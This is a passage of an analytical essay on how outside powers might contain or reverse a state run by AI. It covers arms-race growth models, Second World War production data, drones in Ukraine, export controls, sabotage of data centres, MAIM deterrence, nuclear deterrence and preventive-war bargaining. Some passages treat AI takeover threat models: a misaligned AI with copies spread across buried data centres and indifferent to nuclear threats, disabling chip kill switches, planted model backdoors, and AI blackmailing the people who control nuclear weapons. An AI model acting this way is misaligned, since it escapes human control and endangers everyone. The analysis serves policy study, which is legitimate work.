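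Destroying the state's weapons would gain outsiders little. If they destroyed 30 of its 34 units at the end of year 4, its arsenal would still pass 100 units in year 7, a year later than without the attack. Destroying half its factories and none of its weapons would cause the same delay, but would leave the state with 131 units at the end of year 7 rather than 215.

A large inherited arsenal is also worth less if weapons age quickly. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon unit that buys small drones, warned that drones left in warehouses would soon be outdated (Brest 2026, *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*). If *w* were 50% and the outsiders still made only 10 units a year, their arsenal would shrink to 23 units in five years, and the state would overtake them in year 5.

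Even a moderate war can use up weapons faster than factories replace them. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance’s ‘More Complex’ Phase 3*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2026 that the US had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, a period that included its war with Iran. Countries that had recently fought another war might therefore have far fewer weapons to use against an AI-run state than they nominally hold.

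### The Second World War as a test

The Second World War is the best-documented case of large economies converting to arms production. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compiles data on the great powers' output, arms production and armed forces. The table's GDP column compares the Allies with the Axis, and the next two columns give military spending as a share of national income.

| Year | Allied GDP relative to Axis | US military share | German military share | US armed forces |
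|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.1 times | 2% | 40% | no figure |
| 1941 | 2.0 times | 11% | 52% | 1.6 million |
| 1942 | 2.1 times | 31% | 64% | 4.0 million |
| 1943 | 2.3 times | 42% | 70% | 9.0 million |
| 1944 | 3.1 times | 42% | about 75% | 11.4 million |

Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies had about two and a half times the GDP of the Axis and made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft, 3.1 times as many guns and 4.7 times as many tanks. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed economics and planning at the US War Production Board, published a balance sheet of this production in 1946. *Resource mobilization for World War II* recounts his view that the bare figures probably explained the war as well as any long discussion.

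But the Axis came close to winning when its economic disadvantage was almost as large as it would be in 1943. Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan made huge conquests through surprise, speed and better-trained troops. The larger economies prevailed in the second period, only after they had survived long enough to mobilise. If AI-run forces fought unusually well, the state might win its first battles against much richer opponents and defeat them before they could mobilise.

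The US took about three years to convert to war production, with the military's share of national income rising from 2% in 1940 to 42% in 1943. American factories made about 1,400 combat aircraft in December 1941 and more than 6,000 a month by 1944. Tank production peaked in 1943. The US also had advantages that outsiders might lack. No enemy could reach its factories, and much of its industry had been idle in 1938, so GDP could nearly double by 1944 while the military took a growing share. If an AI-run state's output doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during a three-year conversion.

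Total output also doesn't determine how many weapons a country makes. In 1942 and 1943 the Soviet economy was 0.7 times the size of Germany's, and both countries gave more than 60% of it to the war. Yet between 1942 and 1944 Soviet factories made 77,500 tanks and German ones 35,200. Part of the difference is due to Allied aid and to Germany's need to build submarines and defend itself against bombers, but Harrison also credits mass production. The Soviets made a few standard designs in enormous numbers, while German firms kept improving theirs and began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943. An automated industry might be able to mass-produce weapons and keep improving them, because robots that can do any job don't need retraining when the design changes.

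### When the larger economy loses

China's economy fell apart after Japan attacked in 1937, even though in 1938 China's GDP was 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, and its population was three times as large. Harrison explains that poor countries tend to disintegrate under heavy attack because most of their output is food grown by peasants. When factories switch to making guns, they have nothing left to sell the peasants, who then stop sending food to the cities. In *Why the Rich Won*, Harrison (2004) found that countries' level of development explained most of the variation in how much of their economies they could mobilise in the two world wars.

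In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley generalises this into a criticism of GDP as a measure of power. GDP counts everything a country produces, including what it has to spend on feeding, policing and caring for its people. Beckley argues that only the remainder, a country's net resources, can be used against other countries, and that net resources have been better than gross measures at predicting who wins wars and disputes. Since few countries publish accounts of their net resources, he approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head, which ranks large but poor countries lower than GDP alone does.

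On Harrison's 1938 figures, the stand-in rates Japan and its colonies 1.6 times as strong as China, although their GDP was lower. It does worse for Germany and the Soviet Union. It rates Germany more than twice as strong as the Soviet Union, yet Germany lost, although it was also fighting the US and Britain. Harrison treats the Soviet Union as the exception among poor countries because its economy held together, partly through coercion and a system that stopped farmers from withholding food.

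An AI-run state might have very large net resources for the size of its economy. Suppose the outsiders produce 100 units a year and spend 80 on their populations, while the state produces 25 and spends only 5. Both have 20 units left, so the state matches the outsiders' net resources when its economy is still two doublings smaller than theirs. This advantage would shrink in a long war, because the outsiders could cut consumption as the US did. If they gave 45% of output to the military, they would have 45 units to the state's 20.

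GDP per head would be a useless stand-in for such a state, because it would double if the ruler let half the population die, without adding a single tank. Subtracting what the machines need would be more informative. Robots and data centres require electricity, spare parts and replacements, and an automated economy that ran short of any of these could break down, much as China's did when food stopped reaching the cities. Lost imports crippled mobilisation in Italy and Japan, and a small AI-run state that still bought its chips or gears abroad would have the same weakness.

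### Drones and armies without recruits

Between 1941 and 1944 the US armed forces grew about sevenfold, and the new soldiers had to learn to fly, shoot or repair engines. An AI-run army could train one AI pilot and copy it into every aircraft. Binder expects an automated economy to need no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a state with few people could field more firepower than a far more populous one. Metz estimated that the US military needs hundreds of thousands of small drones just to train its people. An AI could do much of its training in simulation, but nobody would know how well it had learned until a real enemy tried to jam or deceive it.

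Ukraine shows how quickly even human workers can expand production of a cheap weapon. In July 2026 President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Other estimates are lower. The defence ministry forecast just over 7 million in 2026, up from about 2.2 million in 2024, according to a November Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Bulgarian article *Проблем назрява пред украинската отбранителна промишленост*. Independent analysts put output at 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026).

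The ministry's figures imply that output has doubled about every 14 months, while the independent figures imply that it now doubles every 20 months to three years. The ministry's pace is close to what Binder expects of a whole automated economy, but it applies to one simple product and may not last. The Journal reported that the industry had probably reached its limit because money and skilled workers were scarce and Russia was striking factories. Firms were offering engineers triple pay and hiring accountants to assemble drones. Automation would remove the shortage of workers, but the factories could still be attacked.

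More complicated weapons are much harder to mass-produce. Ukraine expects to make fewer than 1,000 Neptune cruise missiles this year, and it still relies on the US and Europe for air defence. An AI-run state could probably switch factories to making simple drones within months, but missile engines and radar seekers need specialised plants that it would have to build first.

Drone output also has little to do with the size of the economy. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. On these figures, Ukraine makes several times as many with an economy about a tenth the size. Ukrainian intelligence may be understating Russian output, foreign governments pay for many of Ukraine's drones, and Russia makes more missiles. Even so, a small state that concentrated on one cheap weapon could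 evidently outproduce a much larger neighbour in it.

The US has been buying far fewer drones. It planned to order about 60,000 small ones after a competition in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The whole programme should deliver roughly 300,000 for $1.1 billion, or about $3,700 each. At that price, 10 million drones would cost $37 billion, less than 4% of a trillion-dollar economy's yearly output.

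People still fly most of these drones or choose their targets, so today's wars are only indirect evidence about an army run by AI. But the US is organising for more autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a new Autonomous Warfare Command, headed by a four-star officer, should be operational by October 2027.

Casualties would also matter less to an AI-run state. The US eventually withdrew from Vietnam after about 58,000 Americans had died, even though its economy was many times larger than its opponent's. The ruler of an AI-run state would lose machines and could order more, with no bereaved families to answer to. Outsiders could also send drones and robots, but they would probably still need people to hold and govern territory. However, drones that depend on a few data centres might all stop working at once if those were destroyed,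 whereas a human battalion can keep fighting after it loses contact with headquarters.

### Why the defender needs less

A small drone with a range of 20 kilometres can defend a border, but an attacker from across an ocean has to ship it to the fight, along with fuel, spare parts and defences for the ships. The defender fights beside its own factories and can use weapons the week they are made. Brest notes that a US war with China would probably take place mostly in the Pacific, far from the US mainland, and would therefore require long-range weapons as well as small drones.

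Attackers also usually need to outnumber the defenders where they fight. Before invading France, Britain and the US spent 1942 and 1943 building up an advantage that Harrison puts at three to one. In Italy and on Okinawa, the terrain helped German and Japanese troops delay defeat even though they were outmatched.

Suppose outsiders can bring a share *f* of their forces to the fight, and need *k* times the state's forces to win. An invasion fails once the state's forces exceed *f*/*k* of the outsiders' total. The table gives this threshold under several assumptions, and the number of doublings the state's forces would still need, after reaching it, to match the outsiders' total.

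| Share outsiders can bring | Advantage they need | State is safe at | Doublings before parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 to 1 | the same strength | 0 |
| Half | 1 to 1 | one half | 1.0 |
| Half | 3 to 1 | one sixth | 2.6 |
| A quarter | 3 to 1 | one twelfth | 3.6 |

If the outsiders can send half their forces and need a three-to-one advantage to invade, the state in the earlier example is safe from invasion once its arsenal exceeds a sixth of theirs. This happens in year 3, when the state has 21 units and the outsiders have 100, three years before its arsenal overtakes theirs. The outsiders mobilise in year 4, but that is too late to make an invasion possible again, because the state's arsenal stays above a sixth of theirs in every later year.

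The state's economy could still be very small at that point, so outsiders who watched GDP alone could miss the deadline by years. In year 3 the state makes 8 units of arms and the outsiders make 10. The state might spend 20% of its output on arms, a little less than Germany and Japan did in 1939, while the outsiders spend 2%, like the US in 1940. If so, its economy is 8% as large as their combined economies.

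The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, and nobody knows what ratio would apply between two armies of machines. Recent fighting suggests that cheap drones help defenders on the ground. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have only a few, because drones can find and hit larger groups.

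The defender's advantage also depends on having room to retreat. Japan couldn't conquer China even after the Chinese economy had collapsed, because China was too large to occupy. A small AI-run state wouldn't have that much room, and it couldn't move its power stations and data centres.

Even countries that could never land an army can reach those targets. Ukrainian drones have hit sites more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, and in November 2026 Ukraine was planning to triple its deep strikes (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*). A state without nuclear weapons might therefore be too strong to invade but its factories still open to air attack. Ukrainian firms protect themselves by splitting production among several sites. An AI-run state could do the same, but a steelworks would be much harder to split up than a drone workshop.

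## What outside powers could do, and what nuclear weapons rule out

Outsiders who couldn't invade an AI-run state might still cut off its chips, sabotage its computers or bomb its power stations. Most of these measures would slow the state down without removing its rulers, and the measures would stop working at different times as its economy grew.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage recommends graded pressure on countries that break agreed AI safety standards. Governments could withhold chips, impose tariffs, restrict financial transactions, revoke visas or stop all trade, and would threaten military action only in extreme cases. Brundage wants a clear trigger for each response to make the threats believable. But if governments spent six months on each of five steps, a state's industry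 that doubled every year would grow almost sixfold by the end of the fifth.

### Export controls and embargoes

An embargo has to withhold something that the state needs and can't yet make, such as advanced chips or the machines that print them. It lowers the growth rate, so its effect builds up over time. Suppose an embargo makes an industry double every two years instead of every year. After two years the industry is half the size it would have been, as if outsiders had bombed half of it, and after four years it is a quarter of the size it would have been by then.

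An ordinary embargo doesn't affect the chips a state already has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tighter control over chips after they are sold. Exporters would license every transfer of advanced chips, and inspectors would check where the chips are. The chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country. Brundage suggests switches that would let exporters turn chips off remotely. A ruler who planned ahead would avoid buying such chips or try to disable the switches, so the switches would work best against a state that bought its chips before anyone planned a takeover.

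In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think that powerful countries could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, because so few companies can make it. But every important supplier would have to take part. An embargo would also take much longer to hurt an AI-run US, with its huge stock of chips, than a small country that had just begun to buy them. Once a state makes its own chips and the machines that produce them, export controls lose most of their effect.

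### Cyber sabotage

Hackers would have to keep the state's AI systems out of action for longer than the state needs to repair them. They would need hidden access to those systems and probably AI about as good as the state's own. Secrecy would help, because an unexplained malfunction is less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-known precedent. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the damage at only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. An industry that doubles every year would make up that loss in two months. Abecassis expects attacks on AI hardware to be similarly limited, because different organisations operate different kinds of machines and could switch them off before the damage spread. Developers can also replace a damaged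 model with an earlier copy.

Sabotage might do more harm by making rulers distrust their own AI. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that attackers could plant hidden flaws in a rival's models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the rival might then hesitate to use those models in its army. An autocrat whose police and soldiers are all machines would have a lot to fear from even a false claim.

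Cyber sabotage would become harder as the state spread its computing over more sites and replaced foreign hardware and software with its own, which outsiders would not have been able to study. If its AI also became much better than theirs, they might no longer be able to break into its systems.

### Strikes on data centres and power supply

Bombing could do much more damage, but the state would give whatever computing survived to its most important systems. If outsiders destroyed half the data centres, factories might stop expanding while the police and army kept working. To bring down the regime, they would have to destroy nearly everything that could run its security forces.

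Outside powers could use strikes to hold the state's industry at a constant size. If it doubled every year, they would have to destroy half of it every year. If they waited until it had grown eightfold, they would have to destroy eight times as much each year, probably against much stronger air defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can easily protect its data centres, because nobody can currently defend buildings above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying the largest data centres would cost several hundred billion dollars in total and take three to five times as long as usual construction. The buried centres would also be very hard to expand tenfold later.

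But these estimates are based on human builders and today's economies. A $300 billion project would take 30% of a trillion-dollar economy's yearly output, but less than 4% after three doublings, and robots might dig faster. So the state might be unable to shelter its computing in the first years but able to do it fairly easily later.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND writes that a state can defend against such attacks by shooting down incoming weapons, hiding or hardening the targets, or building spares. He points out that most of the cost comes up front, and that partial protection may achieve little because attackers can attack whatever remains exposed. A buried data centre, for example, still needs electricity, and power stations are hard to hide.

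The population might depend on the same electricity as the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. A ruler who wanted to discourage an attack could instead put them next to hospitals.

### Blockade and invasion

An embargo fails if other countries keep trading with the state. A blockade would stop that trade by force, but the countries imposing it would have to control the sea routes and either control the land borders or have the neighbours' cooperation. A blockade would do the most harm to a state that still imported its chips or precision gears.

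A blockade could hurt the population long before it hurt the rulers, because an autocrat who no longer needed workers could direct whatever supplies still got through to machines before people. The blockade would lose its effect once the state could supply its own industry. It might fail even earlier if the state could sink the blockading ships, which would have to stay near its coast for months, within range of its drones.

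Only an invasion would let outsiders occupy the data centres, arrest the ruler and decide what to do with the AI systems. It also needs a larger advantage in strength than any other option, and outsiders had lost that advantage by year 3 in the previous section's example.

The state wouldn't necessarily become immune to the mildest measures first. A nuclear-armed state that imported all its chips might be safe from invasion from the start but remain vulnerable to an embargo for years. A state with its own chip factories but a weak army would be in the opposite position.

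### Deterring the project before it succeeds

Outsiders would have an easier task if they could keep a state from getting such powerful AI in the first place. MAIM, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, is about preventing any one country from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that rivals would disable a country's project before it was finished, because its success would threaten their survival and losing control of the AI would threaten everyone's. Rivals could probably do this, since leading AI projects need enormous data centres and are vulnerable to spies and hackers. A government that expected such sabotage would have little reason to make a bid for dominance.

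The threatened actions would escalate gradually from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or power plants. As a last resort, rivals would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. But MAIM relies on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

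Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, so that rivals don't misread each other. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty. Inspections would help tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, to avoid leaking secrets.

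MAIM would be most useful before an AI-run state existed. Sabotaging the training of a new model can keep a government from getting better AI, but a state that already runs on AI has the models it needs. Outsiders would have to disable systems in daily use. Those systems would probably have copies in many places, and the rulers would have strong reason to fortify them.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

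It is much harder to tell when an AI project has gone too far than to recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Inspections would help, but a country might have to threaten sabotage to get them, and without them it wouldn't know when to carry out the threat.

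Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, since most projections say it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Rivals would still have to see what was going on, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

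A second dispute is about whether sabotage would stop a determined country. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a country threatened with attack might as well keep going, because giving in would mean losing its AI programme, and it would lose little more in an attack. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause only delays. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the US and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly.

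Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A country that wants to continue must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. Delay would also matter a good deal in a contest over growth. If sabotage postponed the start of an automated build-out by six months and industry then doubled every year, the state's output at any later date would be about 30% smaller than without the delay.

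Delaney estimates the chance of at least that much delay to AI development in the case of a US lead over China. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack American AI development, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and an AI-run state might be less willing to back down than an elected government that fears nuclear war.

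The threat also has to be believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker for a small state, which would have fewer targets. But an attack could also provoke severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

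The RAND critics fear most that MAIM would make war more likely, because each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and could start a war over a misreading. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed thresholds and inspections would reduce it.

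Abecassis would move the threshold much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than the abilities of a secret model, and easier to prevent, though the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI. An earlier threshold would also let outsiders worried about an AI-run state act before it had robots or a strong army.

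### Riding it out

A country could make itself harder to defeat instead of threatening a rival's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the US in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the US would make its AI industry resilient to attack and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these change. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, with formal promises by the US and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

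Rideout would protect outsiders from an AI-run state and give them time to automate their own industries, but it would not remove the state's rulers. An AI-run state could also adopt the same strategy, dispersing or fortifying its data centres so that outsiders had less they could threaten.

### Why wealth doesn't overcome nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to end the protection that nuclear weapons give. Nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. It needs only a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate.

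North Korea shows how little size matters once a country has nuclear weapons. It has less than half South Korea's population, 7% of the US's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now even the US can't safely invade it. Fearon concludes that a country could become enormously rich through AI and have a superb arms industry, yet still be unable to conquer North Korea.

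He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

AI could undo nuclear deterrence only if it gave a country either a reliable way to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon expects neither. To disarm a well-prepared enemy, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. The defender could add decoys and move its weapons in random patterns that no intelligence could predict. Hackers might disable the defender's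 command network, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

Even a very good attack isn't good enough, because the chance of destroying every weapon falls as the number of weapons grows. If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* weapons survives is *p*<sup>n</sup>.

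| Chance of destroying each weapon | None of 20 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | under one in a million |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one convincing type of decoy might save dozens of weapons and one hacked network might disable them all. Even so, the attacker would have to risk its own cities on an untested estimate of *p*. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine probably couldn't achieve any meaningful victory.

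Missile defence has similar problems. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or send so many decoys that the defence can't pick out the warheads. They can also avoid missiles altogether. Fearon mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

### A nuclear-armed AI-run state

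If the rulers of an AI-run state inherit a secure nuclear arsenal and control it, invasion may be impossible from the first day. The size of the state's economy would then hardly matter. Other countries could still use export controls and covert sabotage, but strikes on data centres or power stations could start a nuclear war. The rulers would probably risk more to survive than other countries would risk to remove them. Fearon makes this point about Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about keeping power than other countries care about ending his family's rule.

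A state without nuclear weapons might build some during its economy's first doublings, and Fearon thinks AI could make it easier for more countries to get them. Outsiders relying on invasion would therefore have to act before the state had either enough conventional forces to resist or a few nuclear weapons that could survive an attack.

Nuclear weapons would protect outsiders too. A nuclear-armed country could fall far behind in output and still be too dangerous to conquer. If it lost the chance to reverse the AI-run state, it wouldn't necessarily lose its own independence soon afterwards. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited influence over Russia on matters Russia cares enough about.

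This protection has gaps. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally's promise to fight for them. Fearon also allows that better weapons could help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital. He worries, too, that AI-made propaganda could undermine societies from within, which nuclear weapons can't prevent.

It is also unclear how well nuclear threats would work after a misaligned AI takeover. An autocrat could lose their capital, family and life in a nuclear attack, but AI systems with copies in many buried data centres might not care whether outsiders destroyed the country's cities. Outsiders would have to threaten something the systems needed, such as power stations and chip factories, and those threats would weaken as the systems built more such facilities.

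### Would this hold against superintelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make it possible to track submarines, locate every mobile launcher or build a missile defence that stops all retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on the speed of invention, because a country with sole access to superintelligence could keep fielding new weapons faster than others could counter them.

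Fearon distrusts arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because no policy makes sense under that assumption. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that people can't yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that being hard to imagine doesn't make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They suggest that humans wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

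The gorilla comparison is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast, but it doesn't show that such a breakthrough would come early. Delaney, who takes superintelligence seriously, expects that even an early version would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt.

A state with an automated economy might eventually weaken deterrence just by building more defences, without a new invention. Suppose stopping one more warhead or decoy costs ten times as much as building it. Two countries with equal budgets couldn't defend themselves against each other, but a state that could spend ten times as much as its rival could counter every addition. An automated economy that started level with a stagnant rival would reach that ratio after 3.3 doublings. The state would still need a defence that almost never failed, and the rival could look for a cheaper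 way to deliver its weapons. Still, Fearon's claim that wealth no longer matters is more likely to hold for a state ten times as rich as its neighbours than for one a thousand times as rich.

In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy said the critical question was whether AI would advance faster than threatened countries could adapt. If it did, a country's arsenal might be vulnerable for a year or two, until the country had more decoys or better-hidden launchers. Other countries could see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, and respond. They might not notice if its AI became much better at finding launchers in satellite pictures the state already had.

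## When states attack a rising rival and when they wait

Outsiders might be able to reverse an AI-run state and still choose to wait. Political scientists have studied this choice as preventive war, which a country starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A country starts a preemptive war because it expects to be attacked any day. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that preemptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't.

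### Why promises don't settle it

War destroys things both sides value, so a declining country and its rising rival should prefer almost any deal that gives each what it could expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that they may still fail to agree because nobody can make the rising country keep a promise to be generous once it is stronger. This is called a commitment problem. The declining country may attack even if it never expects an invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

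Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to a large and rapid shift in power. One is a war over something that would make its owner stronger, such as a strategic hill. Chip factories might lead to such a war today, because a country that gave them up to keep the peace would be weaker in the next dispute.

An AI-run autocracy would struggle especially to make believable promises, because it has no courts or voters to punish a ruler who breaks them. It could offer to stay vulnerable, for example by leaving its data centres unprotected. But Mueller points out that this reassures rivals only if they believe they could do enough damage to deter bad behaviour, and a state that doubled its industry every year might soon have too many sites for rivals to do that much damage. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments.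 For example, a ruler might install military AI that refuses to attack neighbours, but outsiders would have to check that it worked and that the ruler couldn't replace it.

### When attacking pays

A simple model shows how fast power has to shift before no deal can prevent war. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1 a year. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good. The declining side wins with probability *p* if it fights this year and *p* − Δ if it fights next year. It values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain today, and fighting has a one-time cost to it of *c*. In each year of peace, the rising side proposes how to divide that year's prize. Both sides know all these numbers.

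Owning the prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so attacking now is worth

p/(1 − δ) − c

to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side will offer it next year only what it could then get by fighting, which is (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c. The most the rising side can add to that is this year's entire prize. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c]

Attacking is better if the first amount exceeds the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

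δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + (1 − δ)²c

The left side measures what the declining state loses by letting its chances worsen. The right side measures the extra share of this year's prize that the rising state can offer and the saving from delaying the cost of war by a year. The cost of war has little influence, because a rising state that knows its opponent dreads war will offer less later.

Suppose the outsiders are four times as strong as an AI-run state and their strength stays constant. Assume their chance of winning equals their share of the two sides' combined strength, or 80%. With δ at 0.9 and losses from war equal to two years' worth of the prize, attacking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6.

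If the state doubles its strength every year, the outsiders' chance of winning falls to 67% next year. Even if they received the whole prize this year, peace would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × (6.67 − 2) = 5.2, so they attack. If the state needs three years to double its strength, their chance falls only to 76% next year. Peace can then be worth up to 6.04, which is just enough for the state to buy them off.

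| State's strength doubles every | Outsiders' chance of winning next year | Share of this year's prize needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 80% | 63% |
| 3 years | 76% | 96% |
| 2 years | 74% | 115% |
| 1 year | 67% | 180% |

In the last two rows, the outsiders would want more than the whole prize, so no offer can satisfy them. With a three-year doubling time, the state matches their strength after six years, but they never attack because it can offer them enough each year. Outsiders who bargained sensibly each year could therefore let the intervention window close without a fight.

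The formula applies only if the outsiders would still be willing to fight next year. If they expected to lose more than seven years' worth of the prize in a war, they wouldn't attack even in the fastest case, and the losses from a nuclear war would presumably be far greater. The model also treats the outsiders as one country. In a coalition, the members that fight bear most of the losses but share the benefit with the rest, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others.

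### Germany in 1914

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the most dangerous country is one that has the strongest army but expects a steep decline. He argues that Germany fitted this description in 1914. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917 and was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that a few weeks before the July crisis Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the general staff, had told him that Russia would be too strong in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

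Copeland concludes that German leaders deliberately steered the crisis towards a major war while making Russia look like the aggressor. Many historians disagree. Fritz Fischer also blamed Germany, but put more weight on its ambition to become a world power. Konrad Jarausch thought the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a calculated risk, hoping Austria could defeat Serbia without a wider war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) divides the responsibility among several governments.

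If Copeland is right, 1914 fits the model well, because German leaders saw a rapid shift in power coming and thought they could still win. But they badly misjudged both their chance of winning (*p*) and the losses from war (*c*). Germany was defeated, about two million of its soldiers died, and its monarchy fell.

### Rearmament in the 1930s

Germany rearmed very quickly after 1933, and its neighbours didn't stop it. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, and a year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, where the treaty allowed none. The French army was still stronger than the German one, but French commanders greatly overestimated the force in the Rhineland and had no plan for a quick, limited operation. French ministers also didn't want to act without Britain.

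The model predicts an attack after such a rapid shift. One explanation for why none came is that British leaders believed Hitler wanted only to undo the harsher parts of the treaty. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy dispute this in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008). They argue that British leaders saw the danger but thought their own forces were too weak, and expected to be in a better position once they had rearmed. If they believed this, the model predicts that they would wait, because Δ is negative for a country whose chances are improving.

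Countries that faced an AI-run state might wait for the same reason if they were about to automate their own industries. Their chances would improve only if they then grew faster than the state. If both sides doubled every year, waiting would not improve their chances.

### Soviet and Chinese bombs

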